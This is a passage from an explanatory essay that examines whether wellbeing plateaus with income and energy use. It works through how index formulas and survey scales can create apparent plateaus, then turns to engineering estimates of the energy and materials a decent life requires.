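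These studies also provide little evidence about how becoming poorer affects people. Dwyer and Dunn argue that sharing wealth more equally would raise total happiness, partly because earlier research suggests that millionaires lose little by giving money away. But the donors in their experiment chose to give. According to the commentary on their study, people who lose income through taxes may mind the loss more than others enjoy the gain, at least at first. Lindqvist and colleagues likewise note that financial distress and sudden losses of wealth can do substantial harm. A rich household might therefore gain little from an extra $10,000 a year and still suffer if it had to give up $10,000 it was used to spending.

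## Do bounded scales create the plateau?

Survey respondents, lottery winners and people in cash trials nearly all rated their lives on scales with a maximum, and the HDI can't exceed 1. These limits could flatten a plot of wellbeing against energy or income even if people's lives kept improving. The HDI is easier to check because its formula is public.

### The bend built into the HDI

The upper income limit in UNDP's income index is 750 times the lower one, so every doubling of income adds ln 2 ÷ ln 750, or about 0.105, to the index until income reaches the $75,000 cap. The table below shows how this affects a plot against energy use for an invented country where people earn $250 for every gigajoule they use and the health and education indices stay at 0.8.

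| Energy (GJ per person) | Income | Income index | HDI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | $2,500 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 20 | $5,000 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 40 | $10,000 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 80 | $20,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 160 | $40,000 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 320 | $80,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 640 | $160,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

In this country, life expectancy and schooling stay the same as energy use rises, while income rises in proportion to energy use. The HDI still levels off as it does in the published plots. On average, an extra gigajoule between 10 and 20 GJ raises the HDI about 26 times as much as one between 160 and 320 GJ, and above 300 GJ it adds nothing.

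The HDI bends slightly even on a logarithmic axis, because UNDP takes a cube root after multiplying the three indices. The first doubling in the table adds 0.045 to the HDI and the fourth adds 0.034. This bend doesn't reflect people having enough. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* that a geometric mean responds to proportional changes but can't capture thresholds or saturation.

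Each extra dollar probably does less for people, but a plot of the HDI can't be evidence for this, since UNDP assumed it when calculating the index. The income cap has also become tighter, because UNDP's *Technical notes* (2019) set it at $75,000 in 2011 dollars, and UNDP has since kept the same figure in 2021 dollars, which buy less.

When the components are plotted separately, life expectancy still flattens but income doesn't, since Hamilton found that it rises together with energy use. UNDP converts life expectancy to an index along a straight line, so the conversion can't produce a bend below the 85-year limit. Pasternak also found the same threshold when he removed income from the HDI. Most of the flattening in life expectancy against income came from plotting income on a linear axis, but some remained when each step along the axis was a doubling of income.

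Several other measures that Jackson and colleagues used have natural limits. A country can't connect more than 100% of its people to electricity or have fewer than zero infant deaths. Access to electricity therefore has to level off once everyone has a connection, even if the supply in richer countries becomes more reliable. The plateau shows that connecting everyone takes little energy, but people may still have a use for more electricity.

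Future indices may have even more flattening built in. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues want any future index of sustainable wellbeing to include diminishing returns, saturation and thresholds, partly because research on energy has found them. If statisticians adopt such an index and someone plots it against energy use, the plateau will partly reflect the earlier findings used to design the index.

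### An index that bends the other way

Economic historians have used a formula with the opposite effect. Prados de la Escosura (2020), in *Augmented Human Development in the Age of Globalisation*, measures health, education, income and freedom since 1870. For health and education he uses a transformation devised by the economist Nanak Kakwani, which Fundación Rafael del Pino's *Augmented Human Development Concept* (2020) gives as:

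index = (ln(M − M₀) − ln(M − x)) ÷ ln(M − M₀)

Here x is the country's value, and M and M₀ are the maximum and minimum. What matters is M − x, the distance still to go. Each halving of that distance adds the same amount, so a year of life counts for more the closer a country is to the limit. With UNDP's limits of 20 and 85 years, the two methods compare as follows:

| Life expectancy | Straight-line index | Kakwani index |
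|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 70 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A rise from 70 to 80 years counts for more than four times as much as a rise from 40 to 50. (The index reaches 1 a year short of the maximum, and at 85 it would be infinite.)

Measuring life expectancy on Kakwani's scale removes the remaining plateau in the 1990 figures from Pritchett and Summers. The gain per doubling of income falls from 7.9 years between the two poorest groups of countries to 4.4 years between the two richest, but on Kakwani's scale it rises from 0.065 to 0.087. The curve still flattens when plotted against income in dollars, but its slope falls by a factor of five rather than 11.

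Kakwani's scale makes sense for judging a country's performance, because adding another year to life expectancy is harder when few people die young. *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022) quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, who thought that once life expectancy passes 65 or 70, extra years might be worth less ethically but were more and more commendable to achieve. The scale makes less sense for judging how well people's lives go, because living to 80 instead of 70 adds ten years, the same as living to 50 instead of 40.

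The choice of scale also affects how much progress seems to remain. Prados de la Escosura finds large gains since 1870 but significant room for improvement. Part of that room comes from the formula, which gives a country with a life expectancy of 80 only 0.61 for health. In *Augmented Human Development* (2021), the absolute gap between the OECD countries and the rest widens over time, although the relative gap shrinks from the late 1920s. A scale that gives extra weight to gains near the top tends to widen the absolute gap.

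His income index, by contrast, keeps UNDP's logarithm. According to Fundación Rafael del Pino, income has no upper bound and would dominate the index without the logarithm.

### When the meaning of 10 changes

National averages of life satisfaction rarely come near the top of the scale. In the American surveys from 1959 to 2008 compiled in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026), the average ladder score stayed between 6.4 and 7.5. The scale's upper limit can't have stopped an average of 7 from reaching 8.

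But the top of the ladder is "the best possible life for you", and people's idea of that life can change. Someone who once imagined a house with a bathroom may later imagine good health at 85 and winters in Spain. If their life improves as fast as their idea of the best life, their answer won't change. Prati and Senik call this rescaling, and describe it with a formula:

answer = (wellbeing − k) ÷ d

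Both numbers are relative to the scale as people used it in the first survey. The number k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up, and d is how many times wider the scale has become. In that survey, k is 0 and d is 1.

Suppose five people's wellbeing doubles over 50 years. The table shows what they would answer if the scale kept its meaning, if the top rose from 10 to 20 (d = 2), and if the whole scale moved up by 6 points (k = 6).

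| Person | Wellbeing at first | Wellbeing later | Answer on the old scale | Answer if the top rises to 20 | Answer if the whole scale moves up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 12 | 9.6 | 6 | 6 |

The average answer stays at 6 in the last two columns, although everyone is twice as well off. Person E still reports a better life than person A. Redefinition can therefore produce both halves of the Easterlin paradox, but only if standards happen to keep pace with wellbeing. If the top rose only to 15, the average answer would be 8.

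Adaptation would produce the same answers. Someone who adapts feels no better than before, while someone who redefines the scale feels better but rates by a stricter standard. Prati and Senik say that no study has separated the two.

### What people remember

The American surveys also asked people where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. In 1959, people put their present position at 6.58 on average. In 1964, they put it at 6.81, but remembered their 1959 position as 5.92. They thought they had climbed 0.89 steps in five years, but the average had risen by only 0.23.

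Prati and Senik take most of the difference between 6.58 and 5.92 as a sign that the scale had moved. They add up such differences over half a century and convert everything to the 1959 scale. On that scale, American wellbeing roughly doubled by 2008 if the whole ladder moved up, and rose about 2.5 times if only the top did. Income per person almost tripled over the same period. (Talk of doubling also assumes that 0 on the ladder means no wellbeing at all, when it actually stands for the worst possible life.)

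The obvious alternative explanation is bad memory. Prati and Senik (2022) had found that people tend to understate their past happiness, and that happy people remember more improvement than there was. To correct for this, Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to recall an answer given two weeks earlier, too short a time for the scale to have changed much. On average, people remembered their answer as 0.12 points lower than it was, and Prati and Senik allowed for an error of that size at every step.

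This correction matters a great deal because the errors accumulate over nine five-year steps. In the version where the whole ladder moves, it moves 5.57 points, or 0.62 points a step. If people understate their position of five years ago by 0.74 points instead of 0.12, the movement disappears. Prati and Senik tested whether errors grow with time by asking 557 people in Britain about their past income, and found the same average error after one year as after two. But people may remember their pay differently from their satisfaction. Easterlin thought that people asked about the past recall what they earned then and judge it by what they want now. If so, the error would be larger over five years than over two weeks.

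The average answer in Ukraine was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when Ukrainians were asked in 2023 about their lives five years before, their answers implied that wellbeing had fallen by almost two steps. It is hard to believe that a war left people's lives no worse, so it seems plausible that Ukrainians redefined the scale, though people at war might also remember peace as better than it was. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record in the raw answers, but wellbeing fell that year after the correction.

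Prati and Senik cite a study of people who applied to move to New Zealand through a migration lottery. Because winners were chosen by chance, they should have been similar to the losers beforehand. The winners earned much more and said their standing had risen since they moved, but they gave no higher wellbeing scores than the losers. They could have started giving lower scores to the same feelings, or compared themselves with richer neighbours and really felt no better.

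Changes in wellbeing corrected for redefinition also match people's own accounts of how their lives changed better than raw changes do. Among 990 people in Britain, the raw change in life satisfaction over a year had a correlation of 0.34 with how much better or worse people said their lives had become, while the corrected change had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.60. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the corrected change depends on two answers from the same interview in which people said whether their lives had improved. Anyone who wrongly believed that their life had improved would give consistent answers to all three questions.

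In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2021) used a simpler question from a British panel about whether people were more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as a year before. He found that whatever makes people more satisfied usually also makes them rate their satisfaction more strictly. The effects were particularly strong for unemployment and widowhood. If this also holds for money, surveys and trials underestimate how much money helps. The gains in the American cash trial might then have faded partly because recipients began rating their satisfaction more strictly. But recipients' ability to afford enough food also returned towards that of the control group, and people are less likely to redefine having enough to eat.

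Prati and Senik also asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over five years. 42% thought it had risen, 20% thought it had fallen and 38% saw no change, so some people do redefine the scale. For the top to reach 2.4 times its original height by 2008, it had to rise by about a tenth every five years. The answers are compatible with a rise of that size but don't confirm it, because Prati and Senik didn't ask how far people's idea had moved. They regard the raw and corrected series as two extremes, with the truth probably somewhere between them, and don't think that American happiness more than doubled.

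### Strict and generous markers

People surveyed at the same time can also use the same scale differently. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) notes that most research assumes everyone uses the scale the same way, and proposes calibration questions to correct for the differences. A common method is to have everyone rate the lives of the same imaginary people. A respondent who gives these lives lower ratings than others do probably rates their own life more strictly too.

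*Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?* applied this method to older people in ten European countries and found that differences in how people used the scale explained much of the raw difference in life satisfaction. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) instead used long interviews about how people choose their answers, and also warn against taking the numbers at face value.

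Differences in how strictly people rate their lives can create a plateau only if richer people rate more strictly, in which case wellbeing rises more steeply with income than the survey curve shows. If strictness varies by language or culture instead, the answers scatter more but the curve doesn't bend. Stevenson and Wolfers found no flattening in the raw ladder answers plotted against log income, so on that scale there is no plateau for strict rating to explain.

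### Bond and Lang's objection

A more radical criticism is that answers in ordered categories don't even show which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose both people in group A are "pretty happy", while in group B one is "not too happy" and the other is "very happy". If the three answers count as 0, 1 and 2, the groups tie. If they count as 0, 2 and 3, A is happier, and if they count as 0, 1 and 3, B is. All three scorings keep the answers in order, and the survey provides no reason to prefer one.

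Economists had noticed parts of this problem before. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), Schröder and Yitzhaki showed in 2017 that relabelling the answers can reverse some published results. Bond and Lang went further in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), pointing out that people who give the same answer can also differ in how happy they are. Everyone in one group who says "pretty happy" might be close to "very happy", and everyone in the other close to "not too happy". Researchers could rank two groups without assumptions about these differences only if, among other things, nobody in the happier group chose the lowest answer and nobody in the less happy group chose the highest, which never happens in real groups.

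Researchers usually get around this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang showed that this isn't enough unless the spread is exactly equal in both groups. Let the averages be μ₁ and μ₂ and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If happiness h is replaced by e^(ch), which makes differences among happy people count for more, a group's average becomes:

exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

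The spread now raises the average, so a group with a lower μ but a larger σ can overtake the other. The opposite change, from h to −e^(−ch), makes differences among unhappy people count for more and penalises spread. One of the two always reverses the ranking, at a strength of:

c = 2 × |μ₁ − μ₂| ÷ |σ₁² − σ₂²|

If one group averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other averages 5.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the ranking reverses at c = 0.32. At that value, each step of the scale is worth 38% more than the one below, so the step from 9 to 10 is worth about 18 times the step from 0 to 1.

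In a longer version of their paper, Bond and Lang (2018) reversed nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. One was the Easterlin paradox in the United States. Between 1973 and 2006, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, but differences in happiness also shrank. If differences among unhappy people count for more, the narrowing outweighs the fall, and happiness rises with income. The trend changes sign at c = 0.68, where an improvement at the border between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" counts about twice as much as one at the border of "very happy". Many people would find that weighting reasonable. The rise becomes statistically significant at the 5% level only at c = 2.25, where the ratio is more than nine to one. The American data therefore can't establish that growth failed to improve happiness, but they don't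 show a clear improvement either.

### How uneven the steps would have to be

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that many reversals are impossible or implausible. If richer people are more likely than poorer people to score above each step of the scale, no relabelling that keeps the steps in order can give them a lower average. Kaiser and Vendrik derived a test from this idea and found that almost none of the effects they examined in German data could plausibly be reversed. Differences hidden within a category could still reverse a result that passes the test, but Kaiser and Vendrik consider this speculative. An 11-point ladder also leaves less room for such differences than a question with three answers.

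Where reversals are possible, they require people to use the scale very unevenly. Prati and Senik review experiments suggesting that people use it fairly evenly. In one, people asked to match ages to five labels from "young" to "old" divided life into equal stretches of about 15 years. Someone who wants to be understood has a reason to use the scale evenly, since others will probably read the numbers as evenly spaced. But satisfaction, unlike age, has no units, so the experiment is only indirect evidence.

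Prati and Senik cite Kaiser and Oswald (2022), among others, as showing that satisfaction predicts people's decisions a year later. Random or meaningless answers couldn't do that, but the prediction doesn't by itself show that the steps on the scale are equal. The philosopher Michael Plant also argues, in the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, that there are good reasons to reject the assumptions behind Bond and Lang's reversals.

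These replies defend the finding that richer people report being happier. In the app data that Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed, happiness rose at least slightly with income at every percentile they examined, so relabelling the scale can't reverse this relationship.

Whether returns diminish depends on how much wellbeing each step of the scale represents, so in principle assigning different values to the steps can always remove diminishing returns. In the Gallup data, answers rise by 0.4 points for each unit of log income. For wellbeing to rise in proportion to income instead, each step of the ladder would have to represent about 12 times as much wellbeing as the one below (e^2.5), and the step from 7 to 8 about 150 times as much as the step from 5 to 6. Nobody has offered evidence of anything close to this, so it is fairly safe to conclude that an extra dollar adds less wellbeing for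 the rich. But small departures from a logarithmic curve, such as the steeper slope Stevenson and Wolfers found among rich countries, could easily come from slightly uneven steps.

The flat trend over time is much less secure, because either a moving scale or a modest relabelling can turn it into a rise. But even the corrected American series wouldn't show that wellbeing needs more energy, because energy use per person in the United States has fallen slightly since the late 1970s, and Prati and Senik's corrected measure of wellbeing kept rising until 2008.

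## Engineering estimates of the energy and material for a decent life

Engineers can estimate how much energy a decent life takes without asking anyone how satisfied they are. They list the goods and services that people need, decide how much of each is enough, and calculate the energy it takes to supply them:

energy per person = sum of (quantity of each item × energy per unit)

Researchers call such a list decent living standards. Decent living energy is the final energy needed to supply the list to one person for a year, including the energy used to make things as well as run them. For example, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume each household of four has a fridge-freezer that uses 120 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, or 0.11 GJ per person. Making it takes about 4 GJ. Spread over four people and a 14-year life, that adds 0.07 GJ per person a year, for a total of 0.18 GJ.

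An engineering estimate, unlike a comparison between countries, counts only the energy for the items on its list, so the result depends heavily on which items researchers include.

### One kilowatt per person

*Basic needs and much more, with one kilowatt per capita* (Goldemberg, Johansson and colleagues, 1985) argues that a steady kilowatt per person, or 32 GJ a year, can meet basic needs and much more. Williams, one of its four researchers, explained the reasoning the same year in *A Global End Use Energy Strategy* (1985). It describes an imaginary developing country whose people live roughly as Western Europeans did in the 1970s, but without heating their homes, since most developing countries are warm. The country uses the most efficient equipment on sale in the 1980s, or likely to be on sale within about ten years. Its people would use about 1 kilowatt each, barely more than the 0.9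 kilowatts that people in developing countries were already using.

Living standards could rise so much on so little extra energy because poor people used fuel very inefficiently. A family cooking on an open fire burned wood at a rate of 250 to 500 watts per person, while a family with a gas stove needed about 50 watts per person. Appliances were also improving quickly. The most efficient large fridge-freezer of 1982 used 475 kWh a year, less than a third of what the average American one used but four times as much as the one in Millward-Hopkins's estimate.

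Williams also described how the world could live in 2020 on no more energy than it used in 1980. He meant to show what was feasible, not to make a forecast, but his figures can now be compared with actual use. He thought industrialised countries could halve their final energy use to 2.5 kilowatts per person, and the United States could cut its use to between 4.0 and 4.4 kilowatts. Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios*, put actual use in 2020 at 80 GJ per person in Europe, which is 2.5 kilowatts, and 166 GJ in North America, which is 5.3 kilowatts. World energy use was about 50% higher than in 1980. Europe's result suggests that his technical assumptions were reasonable, but efficient technology alone did not hold down the world total.

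### The same living standard in three countries

The 1985 estimate had two weaknesses. Goldemberg and colleagues assumed a figure for the energy used to make products instead of calculating it, and they had no systematic account of what people need. Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min proposed a list in 2018 to address the second weakness. As Millward-Hopkins and colleagues explain, each item had to meet at least one basic need without stopping other people from meeting theirs. It also had to be either the only way of meeting that need or the one that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer. The list covers food, housing, clean water, clothing, health care, schooling, communications and transport.

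*Energy requirements for decent living in India, Brazil and South Africa*, by Rao, Min and Mastrucci (2019), calculates the energy needed to provide everything on such a list in those three countries. It assumes modest quantities, such as 10 square metres of floor space per person and enough air conditioning to keep bedrooms at 26°C at night. It traces the energy used for food, clothing, health care and schooling through each country's supply chains, and uses engineering studies of individual products for buildings, vehicles and appliances.

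| GJ of final energy per person a year | India | South Africa | Brazil |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Running everything | 10–11 | 14–16 | 19–21 |
| Building and replacing it | 1.4–2.3 | 2.1–3.2 | 1.9–2.9 |
| Total | 11–13 | 16–19 | 21–24 |

Other researchers usually quote the result as 12 to 24 GJ. Building all the missing homes, roads and clinics takes little energy compared with running them, even in India, where the most is missing.

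The same living standard takes nearly twice as much energy in Brazil as in India, mainly because of transport. Brazilians rely on roads and cars, while most Indians who use motorised transport go by bus or train. Travel alone would take 10 to 12 GJ per person in Brazil, about as much as the whole living standard would take in India. Producing food also takes more energy in Brazil, at 3.2 GJ per person compared with 1.1 GJ in India, where people eat much less meat.

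India used 17.5 GJ per person in 2015, more than the items on the list require, but Rao and colleagues estimate that only about 7 GJ of this served basic needs. About 20% of Indians lived below the World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day, while the share who lacked a given item on the list ranged from 15% to 93% (for cooling).

### A minimum for the whole world

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues extended the method to 119 countries and asked how little energy could provide decent living standards for everyone in 2050. These are some of the quantities they chose:

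| Item | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Housing | 15 square metres per person, at around 20°C all year |
| Water | 50 litres per person a day, 20 of them heated |
| Food | 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories per person a day |
| Clothing | 4 kg of new clothes per person a year |
| Lighting | 2,500 lumens per home for six hours a day |
| Communications | A phone for everyone over ten and a laptop for each household of four |
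| Schools | 10 square metres per pupil |
| Hospitals | 200 square metres per bed |
| Travel | 5,000 to 15,000 km per person a year |

The travel allowance depends on how far apart people live:

distance = base distance × (0.5 + 0.5 × 189 ÷ people per square kilometre)

The base travel allowance is 7,000 km a year in towns and 10,000 km in the countryside. The figure of 189 is the median population density of the 119 countries, counting only the area of farmland and towns. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues capped the allowance at one and a half times the base. In their model, everyone walks or cycles 4 km a day and takes one return flight of about 1,600 km each way every three years. Trains and buses each cover 40% of the remaining distance, and cars cover 20%. Someone who travels 10,000 km a year would go about 3,000 km by train, 3,000 km by bus and 1,500 km by car.

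The result was 13 to 18.4 GJ of final energy per person, depending on the country, with a world average of 15.3 GJ. It breaks down roughly as follows:

| Category | GJ per person a year |
|---|---:|
| Food, including cooking and cold storage | 3 |
| Travel | 3 |
| Housing, heating, cooling and lighting | 1.5 |
| Health care | 1.5 |
| Water and waste | 1.5 |
| Clothing, schools and communications | 2 |
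| Power supply, shops and freight | 3 |

The world total would be 149 exajoules (EJ, each a billion gigajoules), over 60% less than people use now, even though the population would be about 30% larger. About 100 of the 119 countries already use more than their own minimum, and those that use less all have incomes below $6,000 per person.

#### Food and hot water by hand

The food estimate is simple enough to rebuild from the figures that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues give:

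1. A diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day contains 3.2 GJ of food energy a year.
2. Farmers use 0.23 GJ of fuel, fertiliser and machinery for every gigajoule of food, or about 0.7 GJ.
3. Processing, transport and distribution together take 2.1 times as much as farming, which brings the total to 2.3 GJ.
4. About 15% of food unavoidably goes to waste, so dividing by 0.85 gives 2.7 GJ.
5. Cooking takes 0.3 GJ, and running the fridge and making both appliances takes 0.2 GJ.

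This comes to 3.2 GJ, within the published range of 3.1 to 3.3 GJ. The total excludes the energy in the food itself, which is about the same amount.

The farming figure in step 2 looks too low, however. In the assumed diet, plants supply 93% of the calories and take 0.2 GJ per gigajoule of food. Red meat supplies 1% and takes 4.8 GJ, poultry supplies 2% and takes 2.2 GJ, dairy supplies 3% and takes 1.3 GJ, and eggs supply 0.8% and take 2.1 GJ. The weighted average is 0.33 GJ, not 0.23 GJ. Unless one of the published inputs is a misprint, food should take about 4.4 GJ, and the world average should be about 16.5 GJ instead of 15.3 GJ. This change is small compared with the differences between the scenarios below.

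Hot water shows how climate affects the result. Each person heats 7,300 litres a year to 50°C in a boiler that is 95% efficient:

energy in kilojoules = 4.4 × 7,300 × (50 − temperature of the cold water)

This gives 0.7 GJ, the estimate for Burkina Faso, if the cold water is at 28°C, and 1.6 GJ, the estimate for Canada, if the water is near freezing. Hot water and home heating partly explain why the minimum is 18.4 GJ in Kyrgyzstan and 13.5 GJ in Rwanda.

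#### Less ambitious assumptions

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also calculated what would happen if people consumed more or technology improved less.

| Scenario | Main changes | GJ per person |
|---|---|---:|
| Decent living energy | None | 15.3 |
| Higher demand | Households of three, 80% more floor space, twice as much water, more meat, flying and driving | 24 |
| Less advanced technology | Vehicles that need twice as much energy to run, less efficient buildings and food supply | 26 |
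| Both | All of these | 40 |

Higher demand raises energy use by nearly 60%, and less advanced technology raises it by 70%. Together they raise it by about 160%, because each extra square metre or kilometre also takes more energy with the less advanced technology. At 40 GJ per person, the world would need just under 400 EJ in 2050, about what it uses today. So the claim that everyone could live decently on far less energy than the world now uses depends on restrained demand, excellent technology or some of both.

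Other estimates mostly fall within this range. Vogel puts a 2018 scenario by Grubler and colleagues at 27 GJ in *Socio economic conditions for meeting human needs at low energy use*. Grubler's team allowed 30 square metres of floor space per person, twice what Millward-Hopkins's team allowed. The IPCC gives a wider range of 20 to 50 GJ. Even 40 GJ of final energy is below the 75 GJ of primary energy at which most outcomes had levelled off across countries.

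### How far short people fall today

In 2021, Kikstra and colleagues estimated how many people worldwide lack decent living standards and how much energy it would take to provide those standards. Their 2025 model, DESIRE, adds projections and accounts for the unequal distribution of energy within countries. They find that, with today's vehicles, buildings and power systems, decent living standards take an average of 22.3 GJ per person a year, and between 17 and 35 GJ in most countries. Actual use averages 48 GJ worldwide.

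| Region in 2020 | Energy use (GJ per person) | Decent living energy as a share of use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Southern Asia | 16 | 89% |
| Africa | 19 | 99% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 37 | 66% |
| Eastern Asia | 65 | 36% |
| Europe | 80 | 40% |
| North America | 166 | 27% |

Bringing everyone up to the minimum would take an extra 57 to 60 EJ a year, about a seventh of the world's final energy use. 69% of the energy people use goes to things beyond decent living standards. Africa's average energy use is almost exactly the minimum, but its shortfall is still 13 GJ per person. This is partly because much of Africa's energy comes from burning wood in homes, which Kikstra and colleagues don't count towards a decent life because the smoke is harmful. Africans who use more than the minimum also don't make up for those who use less.

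More than 5 billion people use less energy than decent homes, schools and clinics require. In scenarios that combine better technology, lower inequality and growth in poor countries, that number falls to 200 to 500 million by 2040, and the energy for a decent life falls to 12–16 GJ. The lower end is below Millward-Hopkins's estimate for 2050.

Transport accounts for over half of the present shortfall, but its minimum is the hardest to justify. Several researchers use 7,000 km a year, a figure from Japan in the late 1980s, when the country was already rich. People who can walk to work, school and a clinic might travel 3,000 km a year without being deprived of anything, and a remote villager might travel much further and still struggle to reach a hospital. A lack of clean cooking fuel or hospital care is much clearer evidence of deprivation than a low travel distance.

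### Materials and electricity

In *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards* (2023), Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk applied the same approach to raw materials. They estimated that a decent life takes about 6 tonnes per person a year, just under half the world average and about a sixth of Norway's footprint. Homes, roads and other long-lasting structures take a lot of material to build, so a country that is still building them might need more than this for a few decades.

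Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, concluded that 8.5 billion people could have decent living standards with 30% of the energy and materials that the world uses now. This would be less than 4 tonnes of materials per person, which assumes more efficient provision than the 6 tonnes above.

The Modern Energy Minimum, a proposed standard of 1,000 kWh of electricity per person a year, is meant to stop governments from counting a family as having modern energy when it can power only a few lamps and a phone. The standard equals 3.6 GJ, less than a quarter of decent living energy, because it leaves out fuel for vehicles, stoves and factories. Of the 1,000 kWh, 300 kWh (1.1 GJ) is for use at home. In Millward-Hopkins's model, lighting, cooking, washing clothes and running a fridge, phone and laptop take about 0.7 GJ, so the home allowance would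 cover these but not hot water as well. The other 700 kWh is for businesses, because people also need jobs and an income to pay for what is on the list.

### Omissions and optimistic technology

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues say that models built from a list of essential goods tend to underestimate energy needs, because modellers are more likely to leave out a good than to count one twice, and more likely to cut a supply chain short than to make it too long. Some omissions are trivial. For example, one litre of hot drinks per person a day would add about 10% to the energy for hot water, or 0.1 GJ. Others could matter more, since Rao and colleagues warn that their total isn't a comprehensive estimate of the energy needed to run an economy.

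But only very large omissions would close the gap with actual use in rich countries. If Millward-Hopkins and colleagues had missed half of what people need, the true figure would be about 31 GJ, still less than half of what Europeans use.

The assumptions about technology are harder to defend. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume that the world replaces every building with a highly efficient new one by 2050, and that vehicles are close to the practical limits of engineering. They don't ask whether poor countries could afford this. Technology can also become less efficient. Passenger aircraft in the 2000s were only as fuel-efficient as those of the 1950s, because airlines had switched from propellers to faster jets.

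By Millward-Hopkins's rough calculation, renovating existing homes to a high standard instead of building new ones would change total energy use by less than 2%. The renovated homes would need about 40% more energy for heating and cooling, but renovation would save most of the energy for construction. Some of the assumptions are also cautious. For example, a heat pump can use about a third of the electricity of the assumed boiler to deliver the same hot water. More importantly, Kikstra and colleagues get 22.3 GJ with today's technology, so a decent life for everyone would take less than half of present energy use even without new inventions. But their list and accounting methods differ from Millward-Hopkins's, so the difference between 15.3 and 22.3 GJ doesn't measure the effect of technology alone.

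### Inequality and the energy total

An average of 15.3 GJ is enough for everyone only if nobody uses much more than they need. Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living, as Millward-Hopkins found in a 2022 paper of that title.

A simple calculation shows why inequality has such a large effect. Suppose energy use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, as Kikstra and colleagues assume within countries, and that 95% of people must get at least 15.3 GJ. If σ is the spread of the curve, the average has to be:

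average = 15.3 × e^(1.645σ + σ²/2)

The table converts σ into the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone uses the same amount and 1 if one person uses everything.

| Gini coefficient of energy use | Average needed (GJ per person) |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 43 |
| 0.4 | 68 |

Kikstra and colleagues estimate that the global Gini coefficient for energy use in 2020 was 0.47 for homes and services and 0.67 for transport. The world's present average of 48 GJ per person is three times the minimum for a decent life, but with that much inequality, the average would have to be far higher for nearly everyone to reach the minimum.

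The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that poor people get more energy only when the whole distribution moves up. Governments can also provide clinics, schools, buses and basic housing to everyone directly, which raises energy use among the poorest without raising it among the richest. The extra energy in the table goes to people who already have enough, so it isn't a need. But if some inequality is unavoidable, or if people will work and invest only when they can get rich from it, a society still has to produce that energy to meet everyone's needs.

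### The cost of research and institutions

Decent living energy includes the energy for hospitals, medicines and schools for children from 5 to 19. It leaves out the laboratories that discover new drugs, the universities that train teachers and doctors, and courts, armies and parliaments. A country that used only 15.3 GJ per person, all of it on the listed items, would have to rely on other countries for much of its science, as Senegal does.

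Hickel and Sullivan reply that 70% of present energy and material use would remain for other purposes, including scientific research and public luxuries. At today's world average energy use, this surplus is more than 30 GJ per person. Research and government would probably need well under that.

The listed goods might take more energy to produce than the models assume. Millward-Hopkins's world would still need over two billion laptops, but a chip factory and the research behind it require almost as many resources whether the factory runs at full capacity or half. Demand from rich customers currently helps spread those fixed requirements over more products. If people bought far fewer electronics, each remaining laptop would account for a larger share. This objection is weak for bread and bricks, which many small producers can make efficiently, and stronger for medical scanners, aircraft and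 advanced chips. None of these studies estimates how large the effect would be.

### Decent and ample

In Millward-Hopkins's main scenario, a family of four lives in 60 square metres, shares one laptop, and takes one return flight every three years. Each person takes a short, 15-litre hot shower each day and eats less than 15 kg of meat a year, 85% less than Americans eat now. Many people in rich countries would consider this a serious loss, but most of the roughly 4 billion people living on less than $7.40 a day would be much better off.

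Millward-Hopkins and colleagues treat the list as material conditions that people need before other things, such as friendship or health, can make their lives go well. They don't claim that it guarantees a good life. The models don't measure satisfaction or lifespan, so they can't show that wellbeing levels off once people have everything on the list. A researcher could calculate the extra energy needed for a second laptop or a larger flat, but would need other evidence to tell how much either improved anyone's life.

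The list of necessities also changes over time. Goldemberg and colleagues did not need to include mobile phones, laptops or data centres in 1985, but someone without a phone or internet access today may struggle to find work or deal with a bank. Efficient appliances have offset some of the energy these additions require. If people in 2050 need a household robot or an hour of computing a day to take part in ordinary life, researchers will have to add it to the list.

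## Societies that live well on little

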